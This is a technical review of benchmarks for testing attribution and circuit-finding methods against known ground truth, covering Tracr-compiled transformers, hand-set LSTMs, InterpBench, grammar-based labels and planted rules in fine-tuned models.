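A second program shows that even when replacing and hiding a token give the same result, one still has to choose how to define importance. The program returns 1 if the input contains any "x" and 0 otherwise. On "xacx", either "x" is enough for an output of 1, so replacing just one of them with "a" or hiding it gives that token an importance of 0. The Shapley value of each "x" is 1/2. Adding each "x" on its own to an input without any "x" gives it an importance of 1.

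The three answers suit different purposes. The 0 is the right answer for a user who wants to know whether changing one word would change the output, but it would badly mislead a user who wants to find all the evidence for the output.

Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in AttributionLab. Because the background colour was known, there was one obvious way to remove a foreground pixel, and doing so lowered a count by 1 regardless of the other pixels. One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values therefore give the same credit for the count, which is why the sensitivity and symmetry properties were enough to determine the ground truth.

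A transformer program that counted "x" tokens instead of returning their share would have the same advantage. Hiding an "x" or replacing it with any other token would lower the count by 1, and hiding an "a" would change nothing. But a testbed limited to such programs would leave out much of what attention does, because attention heads compute weighted averages, and hiding a token usually changes the weights of the other tokens.

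### Networks with hand-set weights that read text

A limited search found no published test of input attribution on a compiled or hand-set transformer. Lindner and colleagues mention gradient-based attribution only as something future work could test with Tracr.

The nearest precedent uses LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four such networks by hand. One checks whether a string has more "a" than "b" tokens, and another predicts the next closing bracket. The other two check whether a string contains the letters of "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc" in order, with or without other letters in between. One of these uses counters, and the other simulates an automaton, which keeps track of a single current state and updates it with each letter.

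Hao tested occlusion, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, and concluded that all five fail to produce the expected explanations. Some of these failures depend on which explanation Hao expected. The string "aacb" contains "ab" twice, once with each "a", so Hao expected both "a" tokens and the "b" to get credit. On the counter network, occlusion gives each "a" a score of 0 because the other "a" still forms "ab" with the "b", which is the correct result when tokens are removed one at a time. Shapley values for the answer under deletion would be 1/6 for each "a", 2/3 for the "b" and 0 for the "c", which fits Hao's expectation.

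On the automaton network, occlusion also assigns credit to the "c", although deleting it from the string wouldn't change the output. Hao's version of occlusion replaces a token with a vector of zeros, which resets this network to its starting state. Occluding the "c" therefore erases the effect of the two "a" tokens before it, and the network gives the same output as it would for "b" alone. In the counter network, the same zeros act as a harmless blank. A baseline that is neutral for one network may not be neutral for another, even if both give the same classifications.

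Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter, recalculating the scores each time, until the string contained none of the four pairs. The best possible order would have deleted 42.7% of the letters on average over 100 strings. Deletion guided by integrated gradients removed 47.5% on the counter network but 94.9% on the automaton, where random deletion removed 96.1%. The method was therefore close to optimal on one network and little better than random deletion on the other, although the two classify every string identically. This test deletes real letters rather than inserting zeros, so the result can't be dismissed as a disagreement over definitions. The result does still depend on the zero baseline that integrated gradients uses.

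Other failures came from saturation, where a function is so flat that its gradient is almost zero. Because of saturation, all the gradient methods gave every token in the bracket network a score of zero. Plain gradients also gave zero in the network that compares the numbers of "a" and "b" tokens, but for a different reason. Each letter has two input dimensions whose gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancelled when Hao added them to get one score per token. The way a method combines the dimensions of an embedding can therefore determine its result.

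### Tokens that only steer attention

Some tokens matter because they determine which position an attention head attends to, even though they don't supply the information it copies. Suppose a program checks whether the token after "?" is an "x", so that it returns 1 on the input "b?xa". One attention head gives each position information about the token before it. A second head uses this information to select the position after the "?" and copies the indicator for "x" from there.

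Replacing the "?" with "a" leaves the second head with nothing to select, so the output falls to 0. Replacing the "x" with "a" also gives 0. Changing one token at a time therefore gives each of these two tokens an importance of 1, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. But only the "x" provides the value that reaches the output.

Attribution methods differ in how they handle this. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that an earlier version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers treats attention weights as constants. On this program, it would give the "?" no credit. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies, then uses the gradient to pass the attention weight's half back through the softmax.

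AttnLRP would probably still miss the "?" in a model compiled by Tracr. Tracr's attention is so close to all-or-nothing that the gradient through the softmax is almost zero, so nearly all of the half of the relevance sent through it would disappear. AttnLRP might not make this error on a trained model with softer attention. Researchers testing for steering should therefore vary the sharpness of attention and state in advance whether a token that only steers attention deserves credit.

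### What the impossibility theorems imply

The correct answer depends on many choices, but this doesn't necessarily rule out a correct attribution. Some impossibility results appear to rule it out, though they concern a different problem.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only an attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves near the input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

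For example, suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first model is f(x) = x/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because each output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But increasing x slightly above 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the example to models that have many features but use only one.

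The theorem generalises this. For any score and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose the user applies some rule to the score to decide between two behaviours. Let specificity be the rule's worst probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its worst probability over all models with the second. Then

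specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a coin flip already achieves. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood, and that the models include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition.

A worst case over all possible models may reveal little about trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied features by up to 10% of their range to measure the networks' true behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments, both at predicting the direction of the change and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method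 did much better than guessing on images. The success of gradients on tabular data is partly to be expected, because both tasks concern small changes, which is what a gradient measures.

The theorem doesn't rule out ground truth for a compiled transformer. The Shapley value of 31/72 is correct under its definition, and a method can reproduce it exactly. Someone with the program can also run any changed input instead of inferring the result from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend this, and show that enough direct evaluations can answer such questions reliably. The number needed is large, though. In one example, detecting sensitivity to ten features takes about 20,000 evaluations.

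The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to words. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could cover discrete features with more than a few values, but the proof still relies on values near the feature's current one. A token's embedding can vary continuously, but a user can't enter a slightly different version of the token "x".

Its warning about how people use attributions does carry over. A method that gives each "x" in the any-"x" program a Shapley value of 1/2 would pass a test of Shapley values. But a user would be wrong to conclude from this score that removing one "x" would change the output. Passing a testbed shows that a method calculates the quantity it is meant to, but it doesn't show that the quantity answers the user's question.

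The theorem is about what a user can't infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The paper derives this from the Rashomon effect, which a testbed with one fixed model avoids.

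### Ground truth from grammar

Tests on real language models need another source for the correct answer, and Arras and colleagues use grammar. A verb has to agree with its subject, so when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, they treat the subject as the correct attribution. They attribute the difference between the logits of the two forms to the input tokens, using about 29,000 examples from natural text. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, finds the subject of each verb.

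Arras and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, counting only examples where the model chose the right form. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, for the smaller model of each family. ALTI-Logit, which they didn't adapt to BERT, follows contributions to the logit through the residual stream and treats attention weights as constants.

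| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The best methods find the subject far more often than chance. This would be hard to explain if the models didn't use the subject, so a method that does no better than chance here probably misses something important.

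Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because grammar determines which verb form is correct but not which words the model used to choose it. In "These paintings in the old house are", the word "these" is also plural, and a model could get the verb right from that alone. A faithful method would then score lower for highlighting "these". In all six models, even the best method put at most 41% of its positive attribution on the subject. The rest may be error, or it may reflect other words that the models use.

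The same uncertainty affects the ranking of methods. ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why. The methods may handle the two architectures differently, or the models may rely on different words. Testing the methods on a compiled model would distinguish these explanations, because its program shows which tokens can affect the output.

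The labels can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the parser makes mistakes, though they don't expect these to change the comparison noticeably. They also found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different one. With the corrected subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on the smaller GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a metric based on how highly a method ranks the subject. Compiled models don't need such labels, because we know from their design which word the answer depends on.

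### A specification for token attribution

Before scoring any method, anyone building a transformer testbed would have to specify the output and the position where the model produces it. They would also have to specify whether an absent token is replaced, hidden or deleted, which token serves as the baseline, and what the model returns when every token is absent. They would need rules for sharing credit between redundant tokens and for crediting tokens that only influence where attention goes. The start marker needs a rule too, because ALTI-Logit gave Llama's start token a lot of credit in some examples, and a Tracr model relies on the marker whenever a head selects nothing.

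Once these are fixed, the exact answers take little computation for small programs. With TracrBench's ten-token inputs, the exhaustive comparison that would suit FunnyBirds needs at most 1,024 runs per input for replacement and the same number for hiding.

Some answers hold under nearly all of these definitions. In the program that checks whether the fourth token is "x", the first three tokens have no effect on the output, no matter what replaces them or which other tokens are hidden. Any method that credits them is wrong, unless it defines absence as deletion. Like the disconnected cells of an image grid, such tokens can be used to test for false credit without deciding how to divide credit among the other tokens.

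## InterpBench: transformers trained to follow a known circuit

Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the compiled circuit but learns the weights by gradient descent. A small transformer is trained with penalties that push chosen parts of the network to implement each part of the circuit, and push the remaining parts to have no effect on the output. The individual weights no longer have a known meaning, and the circuit is known only to the extent that the training worked.

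### Swapping activations between inputs

The training relies on interchange interventions, which copy a part's activation from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base).

The fraction program marks every "x" with a 1 and then averages the marks. On the base input "xacx", the marks are (1, 0, 0, 1), so the output at the last position is 2/4. On the source input "aacx", they are (0, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the source's marks into the base run changes the output to 1/4, although the base input still contains two "x" tokens. If a trained network follows the program, making the same swap with the activation of the part that is supposed to hold the marks must also give 1/4.

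### The three losses

Let H be the compiled transformer and L the new network. The researchers choose a part V of H and a matching set of parts Π(V) in L. For a base b and a source s, write I(H, b, s, V) for the output of H on b after V has received its activation from s. Let y be the correct output for b, and U a part of L that matches nothing in the circuit. Strict interchange intervention training then uses three losses:

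circuit loss = Loss( I(H, b, s, V), I(L, b, s, Π(V)) )

strictness loss = Loss( y, I(L, b, s, U) )

behaviour loss = Loss( y, L(b) )

The first loss trains the network to respond to a swap inside the circuit as the compiled model does. The second, the strictness loss, penalises any change in the output when a part outside the circuit is swapped. The third trains the network to solve the task when nothing is swapped. "Loss" is the cross-entropy for classification and the squared error for numerical outputs. The first and third losses come from an earlier method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, and the strictness loss is new.

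To show why it is needed, Gupta and colleagues consider a network of three parts that should compute 3x + 2 using only the first. Suppose the first part does compute 3x + 2, but the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three outputs. Its answers are always right, because x and −x cancel, and its circuit loss is zero. With base 1 and source 4, swapping the first part gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is 3 × 4 + 2. But swapping the second part gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should stay at 5. The older method never makes this second swap, so it doesn't penalize the network for using parts outside the circuit. An attribution method that credited those parts would be right about the network but get a lower score.

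In practice, swapping parts outside the circuit often changed the output of networks trained without the strictness loss. When training included this loss, swapping any one of these parts changed at most 1% of outputs in 14 of the 16 models tested. In the other two, the largest effects were 4% and 9%.

### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on a circuit from the research literature. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords and labelling tokens as rare or frequent. The published evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models and the one based on the circuit from the literature. Gupta and colleagues added the other 69 models later.

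The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled ones usually have one or two. The extra heads don't belong to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained network, and each compiled MLP to that layer's MLP.

The model based on the literature performs indirect object identification (IOI). In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", it should continue with "Anna". The circuit simplifies one that researchers found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One head finds a repeated name and outputs the position where it first occurred, a second copies the name from that position, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. The trained network has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of width 64. Each head of the circuit corresponds to an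 entire layer, so the ground truth specifies which layers matter but not which heads within them.

Training usually took one to eight hours per model on a single graphics card. For the 16 main models, training continued until each model passed every swap test, inside and outside the circuit, on a separate validation set.

Some of the token attributions worked out above also apply to the network for the fraction program. Replacing a token produces another valid input, on which the network should return nearly the same fraction as the program, so replacing an "x" in "xacx" with "a" should still lower the output by about 1/4. The values for hiding a token don't apply, because tokens are never hidden during training, and so training doesn't determine how the network responds to a hidden token.

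### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with compiled ones and with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks only to give the right answers. For the fraction program, they compared the distributions of weights using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the natural network was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

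That is a large difference, but a distribution of weights doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the weights would destroy the computation without changing their distribution. A second, more informative test used ACDC, a circuit-finding method. The researchers ran it at different thresholds, replaced the activations of the parts it rejected with their averages, and recorded how accurate each network remained. Over five tasks, these accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 between strictly trained and natural networks, and 0.57 between compiled and natural ones. Circuits were also generally harder to find in the strictly trained networks than in the compiled ones.

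Networks trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer to natural ones on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a claim, but the differences are in the direction we would expect if confining a computation to chosen parts makes a network somewhat less natural.

The natural networks in this comparison are also tiny, and each performs only one task. All the program-based models lack normalisation layers, and Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the Tracr architecture in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. A model that performs a single task has too few features to show much superposition, which is partly why Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating superposed features.

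### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Circuit-finding methods treat a network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. Gupta and colleagues tested five of these methods.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from another input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge.

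Subnetwork probing gives each node a mask that determines whether to keep the node. It trains the masks by gradient descent to preserve the output while keeping as few nodes as possible. A second version has a mask for each edge.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an edge's value instead of measuring it:

estimated effect = (value on the other input − value on this input) · gradient

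The gradient is taken of the task's loss with respect to the edge's value. One gradient calculation covers all the edges, so the method is fast, but it assumes that the output changes linearly. The fifth method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradients at ten points between the two inputs.

The researchers scored each method by its edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen result of the other method, with ties counting as half.

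| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, but it did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients. An earlier study had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, which can be incomplete. In GPT-2 small, the hand-found circuit for the IOI task leaves out the first layer's MLP, even though swapping that MLP changes 99.9% of the answers. Some other parts outside the circuit also have larger effects than parts inside it.

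ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing is much smaller. The effect size is 0.541, which is negligible on the scale Gupta and colleagues use, although they describe ACDC as substantially better than both versions. The paper names an unpaired test, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 for this effect size with 16 models. The published p-values seem to come instead from a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. The smallest, 0.000031, is 2/2¹⁶, the lowest value that a paired signed-rank test on 16 models can give. A paired test is appropriate here, and it suggests that ACDC was ahead fairly consistently but by a small margin.

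### Very small gradients

Plain attribution patching did worst, but this may be partly due to how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained each model until it passed every swap test. With cross-entropy loss, for example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's logit is only −0.001.

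Small gradients can hamper subnetwork probing because its penalty for keeping nodes can outweigh them. They don't fully explain why attribution patching fails, though, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the edges, and dividing every score by 1,000 would leave that ranking unchanged.

A more likely cause is that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a complete swap. The circuit and strictness losses only involve complete swaps, so they don't determine what happens when an activation moves a small part of the way toward its swapped value. If the output stays flat at first and then changes abruptly, the gradient at the start misses the change. Integrated gradients was designed to fix this flaw, so its good results here fit this explanation.

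Later results suggest that the problem is serious in only some of the models. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on a different selection of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. In one version of their evaluation, plain attribution patching had a median AUROC of 0.960, close to 0.979 for ACDC and 0.975 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. The two kinds of subnetwork probing reached only about 0.85. The mean for plain attribution patching was lower than its median, at 0.896, so it must have done badly on a few models.

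Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a similar pattern on ten InterpBench models. They replaced the activations outside each discovered circuit with activations from other inputs, then checked how often the result gave the same answer as the full network. For circuits found by plain attribution patching, average agreement was between 96% and 100% on eight models, but 59% and 26% on the other two. Circuits found by the version with integrated gradients averaged nearly 100% on all ten.

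Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these small models won't give faithful results on large language models. Plain attribution patching is too unreliable on them to trust without further checks. But as with AttributionLab and Tracr, failures caused by how the models were built may not carry over to ordinary models.

Tan and colleagues also show that a method can have a high AUROC and still make many errors. The median circuit contained 5.7% of its model's edges, so a method can rank most of the other edges correctly and still put many wrong ones at the top. When each method could return no more edges than the true circuit had, the three best recovered a median of 56% to 59% of the circuit's edges. The order of the methods also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. When it was calculated from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible threshold,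 attribution patching with integrated gradients came first, and ACDC fell behind two methods that the team had developed or adapted.

### Effects outside the known circuit

The strictness loss requires that swapping a part outside the circuit leave the output unchanged. A part can meet this requirement by always producing the same value. In the 3x + 2 example, the circuit's part could compute 3x while another part always outputs 2. All three losses are then zero. But setting the second part's output to zero, which researchers call zero ablation, lowers the model's output by 2.

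Gupta and colleagues set one part at a time to zero in the 16 main models. In eight of them, zeroing at least one part outside the circuit changed some outputs. In six of these eight, no such part changed more than about 11% of the outputs. In the network for the fraction program, the maximum was 43%. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, the median part outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs.

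Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, since a part may never produce zero in normal use. The spam detector supports their caution, because setting the circuit's own parts to zero changed none of its outputs, although swapping them had the largest possible effect. They also found that most of the parts in question had small activations that varied little, which suggests that these parts contribute a constant. Whether a constant such as the 2 in 3x + 2 counts as part of the computation depends on how importance is defined, as it does for tokens.

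They also replaced the activation of every part outside the circuit with that part's average, all at once. Accuracy was then between 63% and 100% on the classification tasks, 53% for the bracket fractions and 0% for the fraction of "x" tokens. Constant contributions shouldn't cause such drops, because the average of a constant is the constant itself.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many simultaneous replacements push the activations outside their normal range. Small effects may also add up. In these tests, a numerical output counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.05. Six parts that each shift the output by 0.04 would pass individually but could together shift it by 0.24. For the fraction program, 84% of the outputs stayed within 0.25 of their original values, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

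A revised training method for the 69 later models addresses this problem. It selects each part outside the circuit with a probability of 50% and swaps all the selected parts together, instead of swapping a single part. This discourages backup behaviour, in which one part takes over when another is disturbed. Geng and colleagues used ten of these later models. When they replaced all activations outside the known circuit with activations from other inputs, the circuit gave the same answer as the full network in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Their test is different because it uses real activations instead of averages, but the results suggest that the revised training helped.

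The known circuit can also include unnecessary parts. In the network that copies its input, at least one part of the circuit has no effect when swapped. A method that correctly left it out would get a lower score.

The edges are less certain than the nodes, because the training swaps whole heads and MLPs and constrains the connections between them only indirectly. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the edges listed in InterpBench could leave out contributions from the circuit's nodes, so they kept every outgoing connection of those nodes to reproduce the known computation. This raised the number of edges from 30 to 587 in one model, and from 9–20 to 72–177 in the other nine. Many of the added edges may be unnecessary, but some edges that the benchmark counts as errors may carry information the network uses.

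### More models and more circuits per model

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits and had it predict the circuits of models it hadn't seen. To get more models with known circuits, they applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 more TracrBench programs. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 produced transformers that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. The other eight passed and joined the set.

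This low success rate suggests that the approach may not extend far, even among small programs. It also means the set favours programs that are easy to train this way. The paper doesn't analyse the failures, so it is unclear whether longer training or larger networks would have prevented them.

InterpBench also contains fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues considered 84 program-based models but excluded one as defective and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many of the TracrBench programs apply a single function to each number in a list, such as squaring it or taking its cosine. Different functions can therefore share a circuit, so results on 86 models are not 86 independent tests.

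A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, whereas each InterpBench model performs only one. Gupta and colleagues propose putting many circuits into each model, which would be more realistic and produce more models without new programs. If a head belonged to one circuit but not another, a benchmark could also test whether an attribution method gives it credit only for the right task. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso explored models with several circuits in a 2024 post, *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*. "Polysemantic" describes a part that serves more than one function. Gupta and colleagues credit the post with the idea of adding the three losses together instead of updating the weights after each one. They used this method for the 69 later models and say it made training more stable.

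### Testing faithfulness scores against known circuits

In ordinary language models, researchers usually check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, standardises this check. It evaluates circuits of several sizes and summarises how closely their outputs match the full model's.

Tan and colleagues applied the MIB procedure to their 16 test models, where they could also check the edges. Methods sometimes ranked differently on preserving behaviour than on identifying the known edges. Edge-level subnetwork probing preserved behaviour slightly better than attribution patching with integrated gradients, with an average distance from the full model of 0.047 compared with 0.054. But its average precision in identifying the known edges was lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.62, so a circuit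 can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the right edges.

Geng and colleagues ask whether these scores can even be higher for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Their faithfulness score is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit on one set of inputs. They compared this score with how often the model and the circuit gave the same answer on another set. For this second measure, they always replaced the values outside the circuit with values from other inputs. For the faithfulness score, they also tried replacing them with averages and zeros.

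They replaced between one edge and 75% of the edges in each known circuit with edges from outside it, so every altered circuit was the same size as the original. They used no circuit-finding method, so any wrong ranking of the circuits had to come from the score.

When activations were replaced with those from other inputs, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the model. When they were replaced with zeros, it did so in 8% to 70% of pairs. The score sometimes ranked an altered circuit above the known one. In a model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, this happened in 72% of comparisons with zeros, and those altered circuits agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average than the known circuit did.

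The results with zeros may be partly due to how InterpBench models are trained, which involves swapping activations only between real inputs. But Geng and colleagues found the same problem in circuits from four automatic methods, where it was more common in ordinarily trained language models than in InterpBench models. When activations were replaced with zeros, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 41% of pairs from the language models and 29% from InterpBench. When they were replaced with activations from other inputs, the figures were 18% and 9%.

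They attribute the errors to the replacements, which expose the remaining parts of the circuit to inputs they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 wrong preferences and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the preference in 96 cases, including 47 of the 50 from InterpBench. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit should have computed itself, so a reversal doesn't prove that the circuit was right.

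The measure of behaviour has a similar limitation because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the right answers without matching the model's actual mechanism. On all ten InterpBench models, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients agreed with the full model at least as often, on average, as the known circuit of the same size. This may be partly because the known circuit has to include every outgoing edge of its nodes, useful or not, while the method can choose the most useful edges anywhere in the network. Judged by behaviour alone, the discovered circuits would look like the better explanations, even where they include parts that the training was designed to keep out of the computation.

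## Known mechanisms added to pretrained language models

InterpBench specifies a model's whole computation in advance, but so far only for very small transformers. A less demanding approach is to add one known mechanism to a pretrained language model. The model can then have billions of parameters, but the ground truth covers only the added mechanism. The rest of the network may copy the information that the mechanism uses, produce the same output in another way, or change the mechanism's effect.

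Researchers have added known mechanisms to pretrained language models by planting cues in training text, fine-tuning models to follow a rule, and writing extra pathways into the network.

### Marker words in the training text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words at random positions into copies of short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. These marker words determined each copy's label. Adding the copies made the training data 20% larger. The team then trained an LSTM and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the combined data.

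The experiments used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single marker determines the label. In another, the marker determines the label only if a certain context word is also present. In the last, the text contains two markers, and the one that comes first determines the label.

A model can ignore a feature that was designed to matter, so the team checked whether its models used the cue. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained the cue. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so only the cue predicted the label.

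An attribution method should then rank the cue's words highest. The table shows the share of these words among the top one or two scores, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and cue. The averages were calculated from the published results, each of which comes from a single training run.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average of its components | 0.42 | 0.35 |
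| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On BERT, averaging the gradient over a word's embedding dimensions, instead of taking the vector's length, made the best method the worst. Positive and negative components probably cancelled, as they did in one of Hao's hand-set LSTMs. A method that succeeded on an easy cue could also do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single marker, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews with the context cue.

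On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases. This may be because BERT normalises its embeddings. Multiplying an embedding by a positive constant doesn't change its normalised value, so if the team scaled the embeddings before that step, the output would barely change anywhere between the baseline and the input.

The two checks show less about cues made of two words. Every test text for the context cue contained the context word, so a model that ignored this word would also have scored 100%. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues added only one of the two words to some training texts and kept the original labels, but neither check shows whether this worked. If the LSTM did ignore the context word, the plain gradient's precision of about 0.5 on this cue would be the highest a faithful method could reach. Testing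 the model on texts with only the marker would show whether it ignored the context word.

The team got very similar results on test texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, so the cue overrides the review's sentiment. But the review's original words may also still affect the logit. The test is fair to attribution methods because it checks only which words they rank first and doesn't require all other words to score zero.

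### Decision rules learned by fine-tuning

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted more complicated rules in a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Each rule is a decision tree that answers yes or no using one to four of the ten fields in a description. In the car-buying scenario, the fields include brand, colour, price and mileage, and a rule might recommend only used cars below a certain price. The other scenarios concern choosing a film and deciding whether an AI system should violate a policy.

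The team built 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation. They trained each on 100,000 examples with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them, in this case those in the attention heads. About 1,000 sentence templates kept the models from relying on one wording.

A model counted as following its rule if it correctly answered more than 95% of 2,000 new cases, presented in a format it hadn't seen in training. The team also changed one field at a time, 10,000 times per field, and counted a field as relevant if changing it altered the answer in more than 1% of trials. They report that this test identifies the fields in the planted rule. The test is better evidence than accuracy alone because it directly measures whether the model responds to each field.

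### What the tools added

A tool may seem useful only because the model would have revealed its rule if asked. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to explain their answers correctly, some to cite fields that didn't matter, and some to give no explanation. They also derived a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is a set of known answers and V is the model's own explanation. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If V reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation.

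In the experiment, GPT-5.1 saw ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the model's. The last column shows the F1 score for naming the right fields in models trained without explanations.

| Information besides the ten cases | Accuracy, no explanation (%) | Accuracy, correct explanation (%) | Accuracy, false explanation (%) | Fields, F1 (%) |
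|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Words closest to the activations | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

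RelP is a gradient method that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into predicted words. Only the two gradient methods consistently gave better results than using no tool.

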